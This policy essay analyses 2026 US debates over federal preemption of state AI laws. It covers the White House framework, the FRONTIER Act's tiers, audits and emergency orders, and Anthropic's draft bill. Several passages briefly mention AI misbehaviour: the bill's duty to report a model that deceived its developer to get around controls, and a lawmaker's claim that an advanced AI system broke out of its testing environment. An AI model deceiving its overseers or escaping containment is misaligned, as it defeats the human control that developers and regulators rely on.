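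Both versions favor Washington over the states, but they lead to very different federal laws. If the worry is that a model could help someone design a biological weapon, the government may need experts cleared to see classified intelligence. Illinois can't easily supply them, and this is probably the best reason for federal authority over frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment also thought the federal case was strongest for model development, partly because the federal government was building expertise there that nobody else had. The competition version requires evidence that state rules slow American developers enough to help China. Requirements to publish a safety framework and report incidents seem unlikely to slow them that much, although a future state law might.

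The constitutional argument rests on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer pointed out that Congress had used this kind of authority for earlier technologies, in laws such as the 1976 Copyright Act, the 1996 Telecommunications Act and the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act. He credited national policy with making the United States the leader in almost every part of computing and digital commerce.

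Few people dispute that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, so these precedents matter mainly as evidence about whether it should. The first two acts gave companies detailed federal rules to follow. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is closer to the AI moratorium, because it barred states from taxing internet access, initially for three years. Congress kept extending that ban and made it permanent in 2016. Thierer can fairly count it as a success for the internet, but a state legislator could cite the same history as a reason to doubt that a three-year ban on AI laws would end on schedule.

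### The White House framework

The White House set out what the administration wants most fully in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it sent to Congress on March 20, 2026. On the states, the framework mainly recommends that Congress preempt AI laws that impose "undue burdens," a term it does not define, so that companies face a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones."

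The more specific recommendations would bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the grounds that it is "inherently interstate" and matters for foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it. For example, a landlord can legally reject an applicant with a poor credit history, so a state could not place heavy extra duties on a landlord who uses AI to make the same decision. The state could still enforce its ordinary housing law if the software discriminated by race.

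States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would decide where companies may build data centers, and they would set rules for their own use of AI in policing, schools and other public services.

The scope of the exception for children is unclear. The framework gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example of a generally applicable law that states could enforce even when AI produced the material. A law that covers only chatbots is not generally applicable in the usual sense. Whether a measure like Utah's companion chatbot bill survived would depend on how Congress wrote the clause. Republican state legislators most want to keep laws of this kind.

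In return, the White House recommended several federal protections. AI services that minors are likely to use would need features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and a way to establish a user's age, such as a parent's confirmation. Parents would get more control over privacy settings and screen time, and the government would do more to combat AI-enabled scams. The White House opposed a new rulemaking body, so it proposed relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

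The framework contains much less about catastrophic risk. It recommends that national security agencies acquire the technical capacity to understand frontier models and make plans to mitigate any concerns, in consultation with developers. It does not recommend that developers publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits. If Congress followed the framework exactly, federal officials would be better informed, but the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would be removed without equivalent federal duties to replace them.

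The technology industry praised the Trump administration's AI framework for its plan to override state laws on developer liability and its decision not to create a new agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The Cato Institute considered the framework's allocation of authority consistent with the Constitution and preferred the framework to an "all-encompassing federal AI statute." The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, welcomed the provisions on free speech but warned that the promise to protect households from data centers' electricity costs could become a form of rate regulation.

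### Republican leaders in Congress

Republican leaders in both chambers responded to the framework by promising to work with Democrats on a national law. On the day the framework was released, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Republicans were looking to the White House for direction, but that the plan did little to resolve the disputes over child safety and preemption that had held up legislation for years.

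By September the leaders and the president were describing different goals. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that "Congress has a job to do." He wanted a "light touch" and mentioned the race with China, but said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me." House Speaker Mike Johnson was more hesitant, saying "we may need to do something" but adding that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer. Trump posted the same day that all the guardrails AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Taken literally, he was arguing for one national authority but against a national standard, since a standard would also bind the president.

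Ted Cruz has changed his position more than any other Republican leader. In 2025 he managed the Senate version of the moratorium, which had no federal safety rules attached. By September 2026 he was negotiating with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

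None of the three state frontier laws lets officials stop a release, so this bill could give the public considerably more protection from those risks than it took away. However, the senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have, and they had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz had already canceled a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, to concentrate on child safety legislation before the August recess.

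By the end of September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). He said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Those are also his last weeks as committee chair.

### The division among Republicans

Marsha Blackburn's record shows why it is hard to sort Republicans into supporters and opponents of preemption. She helped strike the moratorium in 2025, then published a draft called the "Trump America AI Act" on March 18, 2026, two days before the White House released its framework. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the draft generally reflects the framework's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. She also proposed repealing Section 230, the law that protects websites from most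 lawsuits over what their users post.

Morgan Lewis' *White House AI framework puts federal preemption at the center* (2026) called her draft the clearest example of how Congress could turn the framework into a statute. It would be odd for a committed opponent of preemption to write such a bill. In 2025 she seems to have objected to the terms, particularly to giving up state protections for children before Congress had adopted its own. Susan Collins of Maine, the other Republican behind the 2025 amendment, voted against the same terms, but that doesn't show how she would vote on a bill with serious federal rules.

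Outside Congress, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has also complained about the lack of protections. In a June 2026 post quoted by the radio station WCBM, he doubted that Democrats would produce good AI policy but blamed his own party for "failing to adopt a sensible framework that will protect the public." In Utah, Governor Spencer Cox and Fiefia object on federalist grounds, though neither claims that states should decide every AI question.

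Some conservatives worry instead that a federal standard would be worse than the patchwork of state laws. The WCBM article that quoted DeSantis compared AI to nuclear power, which public fear had held back for decades, and warned that federal regulation is "rarely temporary." This worry applies the laboratories-of-democracy argument to deregulation. Other states can decline to copy a bad state law, which at least in principle affects a company's business only in that state, but a bad federal law leaves no state in which to show that a lighter approach works.

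Stronger federal protections would make preemption more acceptable to Blackburn, DeSantis and Cox, but would make the bill less attractive to free-market groups, much of the industry and a president who says he sees no need for guardrails. The administration may not be able to resolve this conflict through better persuasion.

### Whether anything would replace state law

The most common objection to preemption is that its supporters have tried to remove state laws without replacing them. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, attacked Cruz's ten-year ban for restricting the states when Congress seemed unable to act itself. Branch (2026), a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, expects Congress to set federal standards one day. He opposes blocking the states first because that would let companies test powerful systems on the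 public before any protections exist.

Some supporters reply that there was never a legal void. Fraud is illegal whether or not a chatbot commits it, and the framework would leave such laws in force. Johnson made a similar point about existing guardrails. This is a good answer for many everyday harms but a much weaker one for catastrophic risks, because general laws mostly operate after the damage, through prosecutions and lawsuits. The framework would also stop states from penalizing a developer whose model helped a third party commit a crime, so a state might have no remedy against the developer even after the damage was done.

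Another reply is that state laws don't cover most Americans. When Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft for a single national standard in June 2026, they objected to letting "protections exist only in a handful of states," according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. Someone in Texas or Ohio has no state frontier law to lose and might gain a federal one. I expect this to be the most persuasive reply for undecided Democrats, but it works only if the federal rules are roughly as protective as the state rules they displace.

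Juan Londono of the Cato Institute defended a light-touch approach in the Washington Examiner in May 2026. Londono said the administration could still act under this approach, but should avoid rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology before people understood its benefits. Uncertainty is a fair reason to regulate cautiously, but Fiefia cites the same uncertainty as a reason to let states respond to new problems. It is as much a reason to avoid freezing state law for years as to avoid detailed federal rules.

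The objection is accurate about the 2025 moratorium. It does not apply to the 2026 House and Senate proposals, which paired preemption with duties for the largest developers, but it still applies to the White House framework's treatment of frontier models.

### The position after the elections

Before November, Republicans chaired the committees in both chambers, and supporters of preemption could hope to set the terms. They now have to get a bill through committees that Democrats will lead. Londono argued on November 13 that this could turn out well for advocates of light regulation. In Londono's account, members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules, but the president prefers a light touch and can veto any bill. Democrats who want a law would therefore have to settle for a modest one that deals with the core concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation."

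The veto gives Trump a great deal of influence over what Congress can enact, since overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber. But it can only stop federal legislation, and state laws stay in force when federal legislation fails. In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) insisted that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. If Democrats refuse to pass such a statute, Trump can't use the veto to enact one. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, and other states can keep passing their own.

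Democrats have reasons to bargain, including the lack of frontier AI rules in most states and voter pressure to act. Still, deadlock is worse for supporters of preemption than for its opponents. Londono's argument seems right about how strict a federal law could be, but too optimistic about whether it would override state laws.

The tech trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment," but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a run of such setbacks, the latest being Trahan's plan to revise the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would survive. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that her office quoted praising the original version. The association estimates that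 preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, although that figure depends on its own assumptions.

Schruers has changed his emphasis more than his goal. In March he welcomed the White House framework but cautioned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." On December 1, CCIA released its own survey of growing state regulation, announced in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). That same day, Schruers told the panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" he said.

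Schruers was also willing to discuss audits, which the White House framework leaves out. He said that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization for objective ways to document compliance. His position leaves room for a federal law that imposes real duties, as long as they are the same in every state. A federal minimum would not meet that condition, because any state could add to it.

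## The FRONTIER Act's trade of federal oversight for limits on state law

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, attempts to set the kind of uniform duties Schruers has in mind. States would give up making rules on a few subjects, and the federal government would regulate developers on those subjects instead. One main sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, had supported the 2025 moratorium, which came with no federal rules, but accepted them in this bill. Another, Democrat Lori Trahan, had wanted more oversight of AI and agreed to limit what states could do.

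Bullock (2026), who analyzed the June draft for the Institute for Law & AI in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that she decided to support one because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 with unprecedented hacking abilities.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The Great American AI Act, the draft the two published on June 4, had 45 sections. Its first part, which resembled the later bill, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body that would assess their safety measures and report twice a year.

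The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the draft's other provisions. Employers would have had to say in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have received $100 million a year for three years. The draft also included protections for whistleblowers, grants for teaching AI in schools, and a review of liquid cooling in data centers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen bipartisan bills that the sponsors incorporated into the text.

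In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace California's law on disclosing training data and part of its watermarking law, but the draft imposed no comparable federal duties on either subject.

H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on July 23, is much closer to a trade of federal oversight for limits on state law. It limits the states on three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, describes this as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies."

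The sponsors cut the text from 269 pages to 74. They dropped the workforce, cybersecurity and research provisions, the whistleblower protections and the money for CAISI. They also dropped the three-year expiry date, so both the federal duties and the limits on states would be permanent. But they shortened the deadline for most incident reports to 72 hours and gave the government the power to halt dangerous models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the IVOs.

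### Which developers and which risks the bill covers

The text of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office published, sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
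| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

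The totals include a company's affiliates, and the company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier. The state laws and the June draft use only annual revenue, so a startup that spends billions of dollars but has less than $500 million in annual revenue would avoid most of their duties. H.R. 9925 would move it into a higher tier once its revenue exceeded $50 million in 36 months. A company with almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

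H.R. 9925 defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the state laws do. All of them set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The bill differs mainly in adding cyber weapons and in counting any help that is not publicly available, while the state laws require expert-level help.

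The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would describe the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to explain the redactions and send the government an unredacted copy.

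Large developers would also need a safety framework like those California, New York and Illinois require. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, which could matter a lot. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

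Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. As in Illinois, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, subject to the same limits on conflicts of interest.

Unlike the state laws, the bill would require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The developer would also have to report a model that deceived it to get around the developer's controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Reports would be due within 72 hours. If lives were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement.

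### Assessment by licensed organizations

The annual audit covers compliance, so a developer could pass it by following a weak framework. An IVO would examine whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the likelihood and size of each. Two competent organizations could easily disagree when weighing, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

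The IVO would see unredacted records and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier report, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplement. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It could lose the license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

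A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct. This immunity would make it easier to find organizations willing to assess models, but it would also leave the threat of losing the license as their main incentive to be careful.

### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No official has this power under the three state laws.

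The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to rule. A developer that asked on the tenth day might not get a ruling until day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

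A final order would require a written finding that explains the facts behind it. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. Until the order was final, the department that had stopped the model would also handle the developer's case, and the developer could bring only constitutional claims in court. After that, it could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

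This is a lot of power, but the bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration imposed a similar limit on June 12, 2026, when it used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this amounted in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public, with no due process for the company. Under the bill, Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing and could have gone to court, although officials might still try to act on other grounds, such as foreign policy.

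Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

States would lose the power to write rules on the bill's three subjects, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. An attorney general who opted in would receive incident and assessment reports and could sue a developer for penalties or a court order, even if the federal government did nothing. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, even timidly, the state's case would have to pause while the federal one continued. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

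### One company's path through the tiers

Suppose the law has been in force for several years and a startup called Tern trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Tern then fine-tunes the model with another 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, which is now 1.1 × 10^26, so Tern becomes a frontier developer. In the past 36 months it has earned $30 million and spent $700 million on AI development, which puts it in the lowest tier. It must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about serious incidents.

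A year later, Tern's 36-month totals are $80 million in revenue and $1.4 billion in spending. It is now a large developer and has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. California's law would still exempt it from most duties, because its revenue is far below $500 million a year. If Tern publishes its framework 20 days late, it could owe up to $20 million.

Tern's next models sell well. When its revenue reaches $4 billion and its spending reaches $12 billion, it stays in the middle tier because it has passed only one of the two higher thresholds. When its revenue reaches $5.5 billion, it becomes a very large developer and has 90 days to retain an IVO.

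In its first report, the IVO concludes that Tern's newest model gives too much help to someone designing a pathogen, and it recommends stronger filters. Tern has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, Tern must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. The bill provides no specific penalty if Tern responds on time but rejects the advice.

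If the IVO instead found that the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If the Secretary then suspended the model and Tern kept it online for six more days, Tern could owe up to $60 million.

### The sponsors' case

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article they published with the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan credited the states with "serious work" but argued that a person's protection should not depend on their zip code. They also argued that a law has to come from both parties to survive changes of president and Congress. That is a good reason to compromise, although Trahan's decision to revise the bill after the elections suggests that this compromise was less durable than they hoped.

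The other sponsors stressed different things in July statements published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill would apply to a handful of companies and spare startups. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first draft in order to get a better bill, and added, "that process worked." The narrower limits on state law are decent evidence that it did.

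Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Officials would learn much more than they do now under the bill, because developers would have to report a loss of control to the government. But the reports would be confidential, and the Under Secretary's annual report to Congress would give only anonymous, combined information, so the public might not learn which company had lost control of its model.

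### Reactions to the June draft

House Democratic leaders rejected the draft the day it appeared. Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment." House Democrats had created the commission in December 2025 to develop their own approach. Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, later said the draft left out too many issues and promised a framework from the commission by the end of 2026, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

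The commission's view matters partly because its members include Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, whom Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) lists as ex officio co-chairs. They were the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, the two committees to which House leaders later sent H.R. 9925.

Labor unions were at least as hostile. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants answered with a "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to a few trillion-dollar companies (AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*). Two weeks later, the Service Employees International Union joined more than 130 groups in a letter against it (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). In the letter, the groups called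 the ban on state regulation the heart of the proposal. They conceded that some provisions were worthwhile but said Congress could pass those on their own merits (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Congress could pass federal rules without preemption, but Obernolte would have had little apparent reason to sponsor them. The unions' position is also awkward in hindsight, because the June draft at least offered workers better data and more informative layoff notices, while the July bill offers them nothing specific.

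Consumer groups doubted that the draft's federal oversight would accomplish much. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules were "just words on paper." Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return." Both spoke to the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Haworth's complaint is fair for child safety and civil rights, where the draft offered little, but not for frontier models.

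Safety groups liked the federal rules better but still opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake," and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and its use of IVOs, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

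NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime," which it feared would expose trade secrets. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter." Axios noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Most of the draft's critics thought it preempted too much state law, though some supporters of preemption thought it regulated companies too heavily.

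### The argument for fixing the draft

Bullock disagreed with both the sponsors and the critics who wanted to throw the draft out. He considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thought passing it as written would do more harm than good.

He favors the federal rules mainly because they would build the federal government's capacity to oversee AI. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to manage it, and the necessary expertise takes a long time to develop. He uses Illinois's audits as an example. Developers pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so he expects auditors to compete by being as undemanding as possible. A federal agency that licensed auditors and set minimum standards could prevent this.

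The draft would have blocked any state law regulating model development, including future laws. Bullock expected states to pass much stronger laws from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny, and he worried that Congress would lock in rules that were good for 2026 but inadequate afterwards. His argument depends heavily on that forecast, because if states would have stopped at laws like SB 53, the country would lose little by giving up those laws.

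He proposed preempting state law only on subjects that the federal rules covered, which he called "a very reasonable compromise." He also wanted protection for employees who disclosed serious dangers even when no law had been broken, and clear consequences for developers that ignored their auditors.

The sponsors took some of this advice. H.R. 9925 preempts much less state law and lets the government act on an IVO's worst findings through emergency orders. But the sponsors deleted the whistleblower section that Bullock wanted them to strengthen. They also removed the expiry date, so the preemption he worried would lock in the rules of 2026 would last indefinitely, though for fewer laws.

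ARI reached a similar verdict on the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Carson welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this objection. Developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks and hire auditors, and the IVO requirement would begin a year after the first suitable organization got its license. Delaying preemption until the federal duties began would be a simple fix.

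Carson also objected that the developer would decide whether a model's benefits justified releasing it. The IVO would review that judgment and the Secretary could intervene in an emergency, but nobody outside the company would have to approve a release beforehand.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Meanwhile, Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate most heavily, was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Anthropic confirmed that the text was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

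Both texts require outside evaluation of frontier developers. They would override state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft also lets the government block a model only if it creates a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. That harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

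H.R. 9925 and Anthropic's draft differ most in who decides whether to stop a model. Under H.R. 9925 the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model and defend the decision in court later, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

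The draft is also more lenient toward evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the department could not set standards for their work. Bullock predicted the same race to the bottom he expects in Illinois. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time."

The draft limits state law more than H.R. 9925 does by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than today to get a court order against a dangerous model.

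Hashim considers the draft better than H.R. 9925 on company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced it to withdraw a model four months earlier. But H.R. 9925 addresses much of that problem by giving developers hearings, deadlines and a right to go to court. Requiring the department to win its case before it can act protects the company further but leaves the public less protected, because an imminent danger could continue while the court considered the case.

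Within days of the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Hashim and Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. But he made no specific promise to address the critics' main objections, which were to the court procedure and the lack of a licensing requirement for evaluators.

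## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require states to give up some authority in exchange for federal rules. Under a federal minimum, states would give up much less, because they could still enact stricter rules. Lori Trahan now wants to rewrite the FRONTIER Act to set such a minimum.

### Why a minimum instead of a uniform standard

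A federal minimum would protect people in states without AI laws without reducing protection in states that have them. The zip-code argument that Trahan and Jay Obernolte made in Bloomberg Government is a good reason to give Texans and Ohioans federal protection, but not a reason to take a stricter rule away from people in Illinois.

A minimum also makes it easier to correct Congress's mistakes. Suppose Congress requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights but overlooks the theft of sensitive biological data used in training. Any state could add a duty to report that too in its next legislative session, whereas a uniform federal standard for incident reports would leave the change to Congress.

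States can add to a federal minimum that is too weak, but they cannot relax one that is too strict. People who think Congress is more likely to regulate AI too heavily than too lightly therefore see little benefit in a minimum, which is a large part of why free-market groups dislike the idea. The case for a minimum is strongest where weak rules could lead to irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic, and weaker where the main risk is that a useful product arrives a year late.

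A federal minimum would also limit the damage from a badly drafted preemption clause. The sponsors of the July bill meant to preempt only state laws on catastrophic risk, but ARI, the safety group that asked for changes to the bill, warned that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Even if a court read a federal minimum too broadly, stronger state laws on those subjects would survive.

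States could also compensate for a federal government that neglects its job. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), published with the June draft, offered a partial solution in which state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standard, so the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." That helps if an administration refuses to enforce good rules, but not if it writes weak ones, because the attorneys general would be enforcing the same weak rules.

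### Butler's proposal

Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group that has fought the Trump administration's attempts to displace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the dispute to the executive order of December 2025. Butler called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now" and argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

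Butler wants Congress to legislate. At the December panel, he said, "The role of Congress is to lead on this issue," and proposed that federal law match the strongest state protections. According to Keith, Butler thinks a strong enough law could serve as a common standard, with ordinary conflict preemption resolving direct disagreements between state and federal rules.

For frontier models, a federal minimum that matched state law would combine something like Illinois's annual audits and 72-hour incident reports with California's whistleblower protections. The July bill already includes versions of the audits and the reporting deadline, so Congress could match the states mainly by adding whistleblower protections. Matching them on hiring software or chatbots would be much harder, because states have taken different approaches and it isn't always obvious which one protects people best.

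This plan could produce fairly uniform rules without forbidding states to differ. A legislature whose audit rule is already in federal law has less reason to write another. But if Congress passes a weak law, states will have as much reason to write their own rules as they do now.

Butler's reliance on conflict preemption is riskier, because the administration has already tried to use that doctrine against the states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comment on a proposed policy statement that treated a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced the act in May with a law based mainly on giving people notice. When it did so, no court had ruled on the lawsuits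 that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

A developer could make a similar argument about a federal AI law. If Congress required one audit a year and a state required four, the developer might claim that Congress chose one to balance safety against cost, and that the state's rule upsets that balance. *Geier v. American Honda* gives this argument some force, because the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims even though the statute had a savings clause. Congress could make the argument much harder to win by stating in the law that it intends the federal duties as a minimum and expects some states to require more.

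### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of what she called her "updated" FRONTIER Act. In her news release, which Targeted News Service carried, she promised the full bill text later. Ten days after the release, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet published the text.

Her position on state law had changed a great deal. In July, in a release carried by Capitol Releases, she promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. In November she proposed "floor preemption," which would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

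| | July bill | November revisions |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | States may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers | More protective state laws stand; weaker ones give way |
| Independent verification | Very large developers must retain a licensed IVO | Broader verification requirements |
| Inadequate safeguards | The government can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal officials can also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards |
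| Federal office | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department |
| Form | 74-page bill | Section-by-section summary, with text to follow |

The November revisions would fill a significant gap in the July bill by letting officials order corrections even when no danger is imminent. Under the July bill, a developer could reject an IVO's advice to strengthen its filters, and officials would have no clear way to overrule the developer unless the danger was imminent.

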